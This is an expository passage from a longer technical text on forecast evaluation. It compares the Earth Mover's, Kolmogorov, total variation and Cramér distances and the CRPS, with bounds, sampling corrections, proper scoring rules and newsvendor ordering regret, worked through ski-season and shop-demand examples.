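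The Kolmogorov distance is a unitless number between 0 and 1, and it stays the same under any change of scale that preserves order. People often want an error in the units of the outcome, though, which the Earth Mover's distance gives. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025), which presents a fast statistical stand-in for a climate model, uses the Earth Mover's distance instead of total variation or Kullback–Leibler on the grounds that it is more intuitive for physical quantities.

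*Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) warns that the Kolmogorov distance is sensitive to shifts and spikes. Its sensitivity to a shift depends on how spread out the distribution is. For a forecast of season length that is one day too long, the Kolmogorov distance is 1 if the season has only one possible length, and 0.01 if its length is spread evenly over 100 days. The Earth Mover's distance is 1 whatever the spread.

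### Every record slightly wrong, or a few records wildly wrong

Besbes and colleagues describe two ways past data may fail to match the future. An Earth Mover's distance of ε allows every data point to be wrong by ε, while a Kolmogorov distance of ε allows a share ε of the points to be wrong by any amount.

Suppose a shop forecasts demand from its own records, and a faulty door counter misses one customer every day. Every record is one too low, so the Earth Mover's distance between the forecast and true demand is 1 customer. If the shop has the same number of customers every day, the Kolmogorov distance is 1, its maximum.

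Now suppose the counter works, but on 1% of days someone types 4,500 instead of 45. No threshold probability is off by more than 0.01, so the Kolmogorov distance is at most 0.01. The Earth Mover's distance is 0.01 × 4,455, or about 45 customers, which is as large as a typical day's trade. Rounding, miscalibrated instruments and slow drift in demand therefore tend to produce small Earth Mover's distances, while typing mistakes, fraud and broken sensors tend to produce small Kolmogorov distances. A forecaster whose data is prone to typing mistakes, fraud or broken sensors should look for absurd values before reporting an Earth Mover's distance, since a few of them can account for nearly all of it.

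### How far one distance limits another

If every outcome lies between 0 and 1, the Earth Mover's distance is at most the Kolmogorov distance, because the area between F̂ and F fits inside a strip 1 wide and as high as the largest gap between them. Pagès and Panloup (2026) prove the same inequality from the dual form in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*. In *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing*, Feng (2026) concludes that when valuations lie in that range, a seller who guards against all Earth Mover's errors up to a given size also guards against all Kolmogorov errors up to that size.

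For outcomes over a range of N units, the strip is N units wide, so the Earth Mover's distance is at most N times the Kolmogorov distance. If a forecast for a 365-day year has a Kolmogorov distance of 0.01 from the truth, its Earth Mover's distance is at most 3.65 days. Forecast C, with a range of 1,000 units and a Kolmogorov distance of 0.01, reaches this limit with an Earth Mover's distance of 10.

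When the outcome has no upper limit, Pagès and Panloup split the line at a point a. The strip argument still bounds the area below a. At each x beyond a, the gap is at most the forecast chance of exceeding x plus the true chance. The area beyond a is at most the integral of that sum over all x past a, which is small if large outcomes are rare enough. Even with the best choice of a, the bound is weaker than when the outcome has an upper limit. For example, if the average squared outcome is finite, the bound on the Earth Mover's distance shrinks only as the square root of the Kolmogorov distance.

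The Kolmogorov distance is never more than the total variation distance, because "at most t" is one kind of event. Gibbs and Su also list Kullback's result that twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So a small Kullback–Leibler divergence guarantees that the total variation and Kolmogorov distances are small, and that the Earth Mover's distance is also small if the outcomes lie within a limited range.

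Bounding the other distances using the Earth Mover's distance is harder. The easy case is a season measured in whole days, where any probability that moves must move at least one day. The total variation distance is then at most the Earth Mover's distance in days. Gibbs and Su state this for any finite set of outcomes, dividing the Earth Mover's distance by the smallest gap between two outcomes. So if a season forecast is within 0.05 days of the truth in Earth Mover's distance, its probability at every threshold is within 0.05 of the true one.

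For prices and other finely divided outcomes, however, the Earth Mover's distance can be tiny while the Kolmogorov distance is large. Suppose a forecaster expects every customer to value a product at exactly $20.00, but every customer actually values it at $19.99. The Earth Mover's distance is one cent. At a price of $20.00, the forecast probability of a sale is 1 and the true probability is 0, so the Kolmogorov distance is 1. With still finer divisions, the Earth Mover's distance can be as close to zero as we like while the Kolmogorov distance remains 1.

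### When the true distribution is spread out

That failure needs a lot of true probability right next to the threshold. Suppose instead that the true density, the probability per unit of outcome, never exceeds B. Write D for the Kolmogorov distance. Then

D ≤ √(2·B·W1)

The proof uses the area of a triangle as a lower bound on W1. If F̂ is above F by D at some point t, then as we move right from t, F̂ cannot fall and F can rise by at most B per unit. At a distance s to the right, the gap is therefore at least D − B·s, so the area between the two functions contains a triangle of height D and base D/B. W1 is the whole area between them, so W1 ≥ D²/(2B), and rearranging gives the inequality. If F is above F̂ by D instead, the same triangle lies to the left of t, because going left F̂ cannot rise and F can fall by at most B per unit.

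The cap B applies only to the true distribution, so the forecast can have spikes anywhere. For whole-day outcomes, B is the largest true probability of any single day, and the region between the two functions is a staircase that covers the same triangle.

Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves the inequality by replacing the function that is 1 up to t and 0 afterwards with one that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a stretch of width ε. The new function has Lipschitz constant 1/ε, so its average under the forecast differs from its true average by at most W1/ε. The replacement also counts some of the true probability in that stretch by mistake, which adds at most B·ε/2. The total is smallest when ε = √(2·W1/B), where it equals √(2·B·W1). Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, point out that any Earth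 Mover's bound on the distance to a normal or exponential distribution therefore gives a Kolmogorov bound too. If the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 10 days, B is about 0.04, and a W1 of 1 day means the gap at any threshold is at most 0.28.

A forecast can reach this limit. Suppose the true season length is spread evenly between 0 and 100 days, so that B is 0.01, and the forecast puts the 20% of probability that belongs between days 40 and 60 on day 40. That probability moves 10 days on average, so W1 is 2. The gap at day 40 is 0.2, which equals the limit of √(2 × 0.01 × 2). Most errors produce a much smaller gap. A forecast that is 2 days too long also has a W1 of 2, but its gap is only 0.02. Because of the square root, halving the worst possible gap requires a W1 a quarter as large.

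Real distributions often have lumps, such as customers whose limit is a round price. If the lumps hold a share m of the true probability and the rest has density at most B, the triangle argument gives D ≤ m + √(2·B·W1), because the true distribution function can now jump by m. Feng uses a milder condition than a density cap: an interval of length u can hold at most 5·u^α of the true probability, for some α between 0 and 1. The worst gap is then at most a constant times W1 to the power α/(1 + α). With α = 1/2, this bound shrinks with the cube root of W1, which is slower than the square root under a density cap.

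### Matching the distance to the cost

The right distance depends on how the cost of a decision changes with the outcome. Fix a decision and let f(x) be its cost when the outcome is x. Besbes and colleagues use a result of the mathematician Alfred Müller that limits the error in the expected cost in three ways:

- L × the Earth Mover's distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f.
- V × the Kolmogorov distance, where V is the total distance that f travels up and down as the outcome runs over its range.
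- R × the total variation distance, where R is the highest cost minus the lowest.

All three limits are valid at once, so we can use the smallest. In the previous section's example, the forecast seasons were 2, 6 and 10 days and the true ones 3, 6 and 12, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Earth Mover's distance is 0.9, the Kolmogorov distance 0.5 and the total variation distance 0.7.

| Rule | Earth Mover's limit | Kolmogorov limit | Total variation limit | Actual error in expected cost |
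|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent all season | 0.9 | 5 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Rent 2 days, then buy for 100 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

The Earth Mover's distance suits decisions where a small change in the outcome makes a small change in the cost, as with rent. The Kolmogorov distance suits decisions where the cost jumps at a threshold, as with a purchase or a posted price. Total variation suits costs that don't follow the order of the outcomes, such as a fine that applies only if the season ends on certain dates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence suits cases where the worst mistake is treating a possible outcome as impossible, and the Cramér distance suits training and scoring. Translating any of these distances into regret takes a separate calculation for each kind of decision.

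Many threshold rules need two of these distances. If a skier rents for K days and then buys, the expected rent is a sum of probabilities over many thresholds, while the expected purchase cost depends on the probability at just one. The forecast's error in the expected rent is at most the Earth Mover's distance, and its error in the expected purchase cost is at most the price b times the Kolmogorov distance. With b = 100 and an Earth Mover's distance of 1 day, a skier who knows nothing else could misjudge the expected total cost by as much as 100. If no single day has a true probability above 1%, the Kolmogorov distance is at most 0.14, and the error is at most about 15.

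## Estimating the distance when the true distribution is never seen

Every calculation of η so far has used the true distribution p, but a forecaster sees only outcomes. How well outcomes can approximate p depends on how many there are for each forecast. A ski shop may have a hundred past seasons to compare with one forecast, while a weather service issues a new forecast every day and sees a single outcome for each. A climate modeller, who does not expect to get any particular day right, may pool the days and compare the forecasts as a whole with the outcomes as a whole.

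### Many outcomes from one distribution

The obvious estimate is the distance between the forecast and the distribution that gives each of the n recorded outcomes a probability of 1/n. On average this is too large, because a sample differs from the distribution that produced it. Suppose a season lasts 2 or 10 days with equal probability and the forecast is exactly right. After two seasons, the estimate is 4 days if both had the same length and zero otherwise. Each case has a 50% chance, so the estimate averages 2 days, although η is zero.

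The size of this effect follows from the area formula. At any threshold t, the share of records at or below t varies around F(t) with a standard deviation of √(F(t)·(1 − F(t))/n). For large n the share is roughly normal, so it misses F(t) by 0.8 standard deviations on average. Adding up the misses over all thresholds gives the score of a perfect forecast:

average distance ≈ (0.8/√n) × ∫ √(F(t)·(1 − F(t))) dt

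For outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is π/8, so a perfect forecast scores about 0.31/√n, or 0.03 at n = 100. Cohen, Tegnér and Wiesel (2019), in *Bounding quantiles of Wasserstein distance between true and empirical measure*, use a sharper version of the result, which describes the whole range of scores that chance can produce and not only their average. In days, the averages are:

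| Records | Season spread evenly over 0 to 100 days | Normal, standard deviation 10 days | 0 or 100 days with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Halving the error takes four times as many records. This rate holds for any outcome with a limited range, and if that range is N units wide, the average error is never more than N/(2√n). The rate can fail when very large outcomes are too common. *A note on L^1-Convergence of the Empiric Minimizer for unbounded functions* (2023) restates a theorem of Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin that covers this case. If the outcome raised to the power 1.5 has a finite average, but no higher power does, the theorem guarantees only that the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/∛n, so halving it can take eight times as many records.

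The number of dimensions matters even more. According to *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance* (2024), the error from n records of evenly spread outcomes in d dimensions shrinks only as n^(−1/d) when d is 3 or more. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many records. This affects work such as *Variational Streaming Flow* (2026), which compares whole trajectories with many dimensions. A simulator supplies many outcomes for each forecast there, so the distance can be estimated separately for each one, but the high dimension still slows the estimate's convergence.

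If the forecast is also a sample, its noise adds to the distance, and √(1/n + 1/m) replaces 1/√n, where m is the number of simulated outcomes. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) compares two samples of 1,000 from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2, and reports a Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.17. The Earth Mover's distance between two such samples averages about 0.12. *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026), which models how long solar power equipment spends under repair, fits its simulator by comparing 43 simulated durations with 43 real ones. If durations were normally distributed, even a perfect simulator would have an average distance of 0.28 standard deviations. Simulating 10,000 repairs instead of 43 would reduce that to 0.20, and reducing it further would require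 more real repairs.

Some forecasters avoid most of this problem because each outcome they predict is itself a distribution. *Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting* (2026), in an application to equity indexes, predicts the next period's whole distribution, measures its distance from the observed one, and averages these distances over time.

### Correcting for the sample

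A forecaster can estimate the distances a perfect forecast would produce by drawing n outcomes from the forecast, measuring their distance from it, and repeating this a thousand times. If the real records are further from the forecast than 95% of these simulated samples, they are evidence against it.

Subtracting the average of the artificial distances from the measured one gives a corrected estimate. Papp and Sherlock (2022) prove in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* that such a difference is, on average, at most the true distance. Their proof is for Wasserstein-2, but the argument also works for Wasserstein-1. Suppose we draw n pairs of outcomes using the best transport plan, so that each pair has one value from the forecast and one from the truth. The two values in a pair are η apart on average, so the two samples are at most η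 apart on average. By the triangle inequality, the samples' distances from the forecast therefore differ by at most η on average.

The uncorrected distance is at least η on average, so η lies between the corrected and uncorrected distances, apart from chance variation. Suppose a forecast spreads the season evenly over 0 to 100 days and its distance from 100 records is 5 days. The corrected distance is 5 − 3.1 = 1.9 days.

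The correction is too large when the forecast is clearly wrong. If the true season is instead spread evenly over 20 to 120 days, F̂ is above F by 0.2 over most of the range, which is at least four standard deviations of the sampling noise. Noise that doesn't change the sign of the gap cancels out on average, so the mean measured distance is 20 days, which is the true distance. Subtracting 3.1 days makes the estimate too low.

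### Shift and spread

Repairing a forecast requires knowing what kind of error it has. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits the Earth Mover's distance exactly into four parts, for forecasts that are too high, too low, too spread out and too narrow.

The distance can be split into upward shift, downward shift, wider spread and narrower spread by comparing central intervals, such as the middle 50% or 90% of each distribution. At each coverage level, the total difference is the gap between the intervals' lower ends plus the gap between their upper ends. The difference in the intervals' widths counts as spread, and the rest counts as shift, which is zero if one interval lies inside the other. Averaging each of the four parts over all coverage levels from 0 to 100% and halving the results gives their contributions to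 the distance.

In the earlier example, the forecast seasons were 2, 6 and 10 days with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true seasons were 3, 6 and 12 days with the same probabilities, and the distance was 0.9 days. The middle 50% runs from 2 to 6 days in the forecast and from 3 to 6 in truth, so the forecast interval is one day too wide, as is every central interval up to 60%. The middle 90% runs from 2 to 10 days in the forecast and from 3 to 12 in truth, so the forecast interval is one day too narrow and also too low. Of the 0.9 days, 0.4 comes from intervals that are too low, 0.3 from intervals that are too wide and 0.2 from intervals that are too narrow.

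Resin and colleagues show that all four parts can be positive at once, though they rarely found this in practice. When they applied a similar split of the Cramér distance to climate models' predictions of temperature extremes, most models' predictions were biased upward or downward, and most were too spread out. With few records, sampling noise also adds to these parts.

### One outcome per forecast

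When there is only one outcome y, all the forecast probability has to move to y, so the distance is the average of |X − y|, where X is drawn from the forecast. If this distance is used as a score, with lower being better, a forecaster can improve their expected score by reporting a distribution they don't believe.

Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. An honest forecast scores 0.7 when the outcome is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0, for an average of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A forecast that gives 0 a probability of 1 scores 1 when the outcome is 1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.30. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gives 1 a probability of q has an average score of 0.3 + 0.4q, so the best average score comes from setting q to zero.

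The same thing happens with any numerical outcome. The expected score is the average, over draws X from the forecast, of X's expected distance from the outcome. No value is closer to the outcome on average than the true median, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by putting all the probability there.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first such rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score for yes/no forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general idea in 1956.

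Having several outcomes per forecast does not immediately solve the problem. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, call a distance k-proper if no forecast has a smaller expected distance from k outcomes than the true distribution does. If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true distribution's average Earth Mover's distance from a single outcome is 1/3, but a forecast of exactly 1/2 has an average distance of only 1/4. For k outcomes, they tried a forecast that puts equal probability on k evenly spaced points. In simulations, its average distance was smaller than the true distribution's for every k up to 25. A sample consists of separate points, so a forecast made of well-placed points matches it better than a smooth one.

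The Kolmogorov distance fails in the same way, for up to five outcomes in the example from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues. Both distances are safe in the limit of many outcomes, but they point out that it is hard to know whether a given number of outcomes, k, is large enough. They advise ranking models with a distance that is proper for every k.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, repairs the average distance by subtracting a term for the forecast's own spread:

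CRPS(p̂, y) = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score also equals ∫ (F̂(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt, where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 when t is at or above the outcome y and 0 otherwise. It is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for numerical outcomes.

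In the yes/no example, two draws from the honest forecast differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Subtracting half of that gives the honest forecast a CRPS of 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.21. The false certainty has no spread to subtract, so its score stays at 0.30, which is now worse than the honest forecast's.

| Forecast probability of a 1 (truth 0.3) | Average distance to the outcome | Average CRPS | True Earth Mover's distance | True Cramér distance |
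|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

In each row, the average CRPS is the true Cramér distance plus 0.21. This constant is half the average absolute difference between two independent outcomes from the true distribution, so it does not depend on the forecast. The CRPS therefore estimates the Cramér distance plus a constant, not the Earth Mover's distance. *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* shows that the same relation holds for a set of recorded outcomes. A forecast's mean CRPS over the records differs from its Cramér distance from them by an amount that does not depend on the forecast, so both rank forecasts in the same order.

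The constant is usually unknown, so a mean CRPS of 4 days may come from a poor forecast or from a season that is hard to predict. Differences between forecasts are easier to interpret. If another forecast's mean CRPS for the same days is 0.25 days lower over a long record, our forecast's Cramér distance from the true distribution averages at least 0.25 days.

The Cramér distance also bounds η, the Earth Mover's distance. *Statistical Error Bounds for Generative Solvers of Chaotic PDEs* (2026) proves that the Cramér distance is at most twice the Earth Mover's distance. For outcomes on a line, it is at most equal to the Earth Mover's distance, because the gap between two distribution functions never exceeds 1 and squaring it cannot make it larger. Our forecast's average Cramér distance is 0.25 days, so its average η is at least 0.25 days. If outcomes have a range of N units, the Earth Mover's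 distance is at most √(N × Cramér distance). With a range of 100 days, a Cramér distance of 0.25 days allows an η of up to 5 days.

The two distances can also rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. If the season always lasts 10 days, a forecast of 11 days has an η of 1 and a CRPS of 1. A forecast with 90% on day 10 and 10% on day 30 has an η of 2 but a CRPS of 0.2. Waghmare and Ziegel make the same point about proper scores in general, and conclude that the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used.

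If the forecast is a small set of simulated outcomes, the average of |X − X′| should leave out each outcome's comparison with itself. Otherwise the score penalises forecasts for having few simulations.

### Training a model on the distance

The same flaw affects models that learn to forecast. Most learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error on a small batch of outcomes. In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues showed that these adjustments are biased under the Earth Mover's distance, and that the bias can lead to the wrong forecast however long the training goes on.

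For a yes/no event, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the forecast and a batch of outcomes is |q − s|, where q is the forecast probability and s is the share of the batch in which the event happened. The average distance over many batches is smallest when q is the median of s. If the event has a true probability of 5% and each batch has ten outcomes, about 60% of batches do not contain the event. The median is then zero, and a model trained to minimize the average distance learns that the event is impossible. With batches of ten, this happens to every event with a probability below 6.7%.

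Bellemare and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict a song's release year as a distribution over 1922 to 2011. Training on the Earth Mover's distance to the sample gave much worse results than training on the Cramér distance, even when judged by the Earth Mover's distance.

Later work mostly uses the CRPS for training and scoring, and the Earth Mover's distance for comparing two distributions that are both available. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, train their model on an approximation of the CRPS and use the Earth Mover's distance to measure how much a forecast changes between updates. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) points out that a model that learns by scoring its quantiles minimises a form of the CRPS, and that such models are commonly but wrongly described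 as minimising the Wasserstein distance.

### Pooling many forecasts and outcomes

A forecaster with one outcome per day can pool a year of forecasts into one distribution and a year of outcomes into another, and measure the distance between them. The pooled distance is at most the average of the daily distances, because the pooled gap at each threshold is the average of the daily gaps, and gaps with opposite signs cancel.

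The errors can cancel completely. Suppose a shop will have exactly 10 customers on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, and the forecast says 40 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. Each forecast is wrong by 30 customers, so the average distance is 30. Pooled over the two days, the forecasts and the outcomes both put probability one half on 10 and one half on 40, so the pooled distance is zero.

Something similar shows up in real forecasts. Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, compared ways of turning coarse rain forecasts for Switzerland into detailed ones. They calculated the CRPS separately for each place and six-hour period, and the Earth Mover's distance after pooling all places, times and simulations. Both are expressed as skill, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the usual summer rainfall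 at each place, and negative values are worse. For a storm in June 2021, two weeks ahead, they found:

| Forecast | CRPS skill | Pooled Earth Mover's skill |
|---|---|---|
| A single coarse forecast | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| 50 AI-generated detailed versions of that forecast | −0.16 | 0.85 |
| AI-generated detailed versions of 50 coarse forecasts | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The forecast with the best pooled skill in the table has the worst CRPS. Over the whole region and both days, it had nearly the right amounts of light and heavy rain, but it put them in the wrong places or at the wrong times. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a particular valley should go by the CRPS. The pooled distance is more useful to a planner who needs to know how much heavy rain to expect in the country, but not where it will fall.

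Pooled records are also often correlated. Rain at two points a kilometre apart is nearly the same, so a million grid values from one storm contain much less information than a million independent records, and the 1/√n rule would greatly overstate the accuracy of an estimate based on them.

### Comparing two forecasts for the same day

The Earth Mover's distance between two forecasts can reveal an error without any observed outcome. Van Belle and colleagues simulated two forecasters who each predict demand three days ahead, then two, then one. Their average CRPS is practically the same at every stage (2.9, 1.4 and 0.8). The first forecaster's errors stay on the same side of the truth as they shrink, while the second's switch sides with each update. The Earth Mover's distance between the initial forecast and the first update is 2 units for the first forecaster and 6 for the second.

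The erratic forecaster's first two forecasts are 6 units apart, so by the triangle inequality their errors must add up to at least 6. In this simulation the errors add up to exactly 6, because the forecast means miss by 4 units three days ahead and by 2 units two days ahead. Similar forecasts can also be inaccurate, since the steady forecaster starts with the same error of 4.

The changes also cost money. A simulated trader who ordered stock three days ahead and paid to revise the order earned 0.8% to 3.5% more with the steady forecaster. A trader who placed the whole order on the last day earned the same with either forecaster.

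### Putting a bound on η

By the triangle inequality, η is at most the sum of three distances: from the forecast to the past records, from the records to the distribution that produced them, and from that distribution to the one that will apply next. A decision maker who needs a single number for η can use this sum as an upper bound.

The forecaster can calculate the distance from the forecast to the records exactly. It may be very small if the forecaster fitted the forecast to those records, or zero if the forecaster uses the records themselves as the forecast. Using the records this way does no harm, because the distance from the records to the true distribution does not depend on the forecast.

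To bound the distance between n records and the distribution they came from, the decision maker needs an upper limit N on the outcome. Cohen and colleagues looked for the distribution that makes this distance largest at a given confidence level. For large n, it is a mixture of a uniform distribution and two point masses at the ends of the range, and the point masses come to hold most of the probability as the confidence level rises. When they hold all of it, the distance stays below about 0.98·N/√n in 95% of samples. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a guarantee for any n. It limits the Kolmogorov distance, and multiplying that limit by N gives a bound of 1.36·N/√n at the same 95% level.

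These limits are cautious, and most real distributions are much closer to their samples. A common alternative is to draw n records at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and see how far such samples usually fall from the full set. This gives a smaller number but ignores outcomes missing from the records. If 1% of seasons last 1,000 days, there is a 37% chance that 100 past seasons include none of them, and in that case resampling cannot reveal the missing 10 days of η. Without any limit on the outcome or its tail, no number of records can bound η.

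The distance from the past distribution to the future one is an allowance for change. Besbes and colleagues write it as ε and let every past record come from its own distribution, as long as each is within ε of the future one. Their analysis takes ε as given, so the decision maker has to supply it. One way is to see how much the records have changed before. Suppose a shop has 400 seasons on record, none longer than 100 days, and the distance between the first 200 and the last 200 is 5 days. For evenly spread seasons, chance alone would produce about 3.1 days, so the real change is probably between 1.9 and 5, and a cautious shop would allow 5. Then if its forecast is 3 days from the records:

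| Distance | How the shop finds it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to records | Calculated exactly | 3.0 |
| Records to their source | 0.98 × 100/√400 | 4.9 |
| Past to future | Judgement, based on past change | 5.0 |
| Upper bound on η | Sum | 12.9 |

If the forecast changes from day to day, the decision maker can apply the same steps to groups of days with similar forecasts. Errors can cancel within wide groups, as in the Monday and Tuesday example, but narrow groups contain few records, which makes the sampling term large. The allowance for change is the weakest part of the bound, since the future may differ from the past by more than any change seen in the past. A decision maker who cannot justify any particular allowance can use rules that need no estimate of η.

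## Ordering stock and setting a price: the loss from trusting the forecast

A shop that orders stock by the plug-in rule, treating its forecast as exactly true, loses at most a fixed amount of money per unit of Earth Mover's distance. A seller who sets a price by the same rule can lose all the revenue to an error of one cent. A small change in demand changes the shop's cost only slightly, but the seller loses the whole sale if the most a buyer will pay falls just below the price.

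### How much to order

A shop has to order before it knows demand. Each unit short costs u, usually the lost profit, and each unit left over costs h. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller whose unsold papers are worthless the next day.

Suppose the shop is considering an order of a units and wonders about one more. The extra unit saves u if demand is above a and costs h if it is not. It therefore changes the expected cost by

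h·F(a) − u·(1 − F(a)) = (u + h)·(F(a) − q), where q = u/(u + h)

This is negative as long as F(a) is below q, so the shop should keep adding units until F(a) reaches q. The best order, a*, is the q quantile of demand. Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, call q the critical quantile. If a unit short costs 9 and a unit over costs 1, q is 0.9, and the shop should order enough to meet demand nine times out of ten.

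The plug-in rule orders the q quantile of the forecast, which we write â. Adding up the changes in cost between the two orders gives the regret exactly, as Chen and Ma show:

regret = (u + h) × ∫ |F(t) − q| dt, taken over all t between a* and â

To bring in the forecast's distribution function, suppose that â is above a*. At every t from a* up to â, F(t) is at least q, because t has reached the best order. F̂(t) is still below q, because the plug-in rule would otherwise have stopped there. So q lies between the two functions, and the gap from F(t) to q is smaller than the gap from F(t) to F̂(t). If â is below a*, the same argument works with F and F̂ exchanged. Hence

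regret ≤ (u + h) × (area between F and F̂ from one order to the other) ≤ (u + h)·η

because η, the Earth Mover's distance, is the whole area between F and F̂.

Take the earlier example again, now with units of demand in place of days. The forecast puts probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on demands of 2, 6 and 10, the true demands are 3, 6 and 12, and η is 0.9. With u = 9 and h = 1, the plug-in rule orders 10. Half the time 7 units are left over, three times in ten 4 are left over, and one time in five the shop is 2 short:

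0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 × 9 = 8.3

The best order is 12, which costs 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.3. Ordering 10 instead gives a regret of 2, while the guarantee only limits the regret to (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9. Most of that gap comes from the forecast's error in the small demands, which it puts at 2 instead of 3. This error contributes 0.5 of the 0.9 but does not affect the choice between 10 and 12. Counting only the area between the two orders, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, lowers the guarantee to (9 + 1) × 0.4 = 4.

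Other shops with the same forecast and the same u + h = 10 have the same guarantee of 9 but quite different regrets:

| Cost per unit short (u) | Cost per unit over (h) | Critical quantile | Plug-in order | Best order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

### When the guarantee is tight and when it is loose

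The bound can hold with equality. Suppose a shop stocks a spare part, with u = 9 and h = 1 as before, and forecasts no demand in 90% of months and an order for 100 in the other 10%. F̂ reaches 0.9 at zero, so the plug-in rule stocks nothing. If the true chance of an order is 11%, η is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Stocking nothing costs 0.11 × 100 × 9 = 99 on average and stocking 100 costs 0.89 × 100 = 89, so the regret is 10, which equals (u + h)·η.

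No rule can avoid this kind of loss entirely. If the true chance might equally be 9% or 11%, a shop that stocks 50 has a regret of 5 in either case, and any other quantity has a larger regret in one of them. Besbes and colleagues use a pair of distributions like this to prove that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least half of (u + h)·η. The plug-in rule's guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible, and the rule needs no estimate of η.

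For smooth demand, the guarantee is far larger than the actual regret. Suppose true demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and every value in the forecast is 2 too high. The shop orders 92 instead of 90. The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so the regret is only 0.2, while the guarantee is 10 × 2 = 20. If every value were 4 too high, the regret would quadruple to 0.8.

The Kolmogorov distance D, the largest gap between F and F̂, gives a bound on the regret. If the true density is at least γ near the best order, the plug-in order is off by at most D/γ. Each misordered unit costs at most (u + h)·D, so the regret is at most (u + h)·D²/γ. In the example, D is 0.02 and γ is 0.01, so the bound is 0.4.

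Chen and Ma use the same reasoning to work out how fast the regret falls as n grows, when the shop uses n past demands as its forecast. The forecast's Kolmogorov distance from the source shrinks as 1/√n. With smooth demand the regret shrinks as 1/n, so four times as many records cut it to a quarter. If F jumps past q at the best order, as it can with the spare part, the regret shrinks only as 1/√n, so four times as many records halve it. Every rate between these two is possible, depending on how quickly F leaves the level q near the best order. Chen and Ma also prove that no other way of using the records gives a faster rate, even if the shop knows how smooth demand is.

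### Averaging over all shops

Someone who supplies a forecast to many shops may not know their costs. Suppose that u + h is the same for all of them and that their critical quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then their average regret is

(u + h)/2 × ∫ (F(t) − F̂(t))² dt

which is (u + h)/2 times the Cramér distance. To see why, fix a demand level t. It lies between a shop's two orders only if the shop's q lies between F(t) and F̂(t), and such a shop loses (u + h)·|F(t) − q| there. Averaged over q, those losses form a triangle whose two equal sides are the gap between the functions, with an area of half the gap squared. In the example the Cramér distance is 0.5² × 1 + 0.2² × 2 = 0.33, so the average regret is 5 × 0.33 = 1.65.

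The same result follows from two known facts about the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). First, the CRPS is twice the pinball loss, also called the quantile loss, integrated over all quantile levels (*Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, 2026), and the newsvendor cost is the pinball loss when u + h = 1. Second, the average CRPS is the Cramér distance plus a term that does not depend on the forecast (*Distributional regression with reject option*, 2025). Removing that term and halving the rest gives the average regret.

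A forecaster with a better average CRPS saves shops money on average, though not necessarily any particular shop. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the general point that choosing the CRPS amounts to assuming a cost structure, which may put too little weight on the part of the distribution that matters for a given decision. A shop that knows its own u and h can instead score each forecaster by the cost of following the forecast, and this cost is also a proper score.

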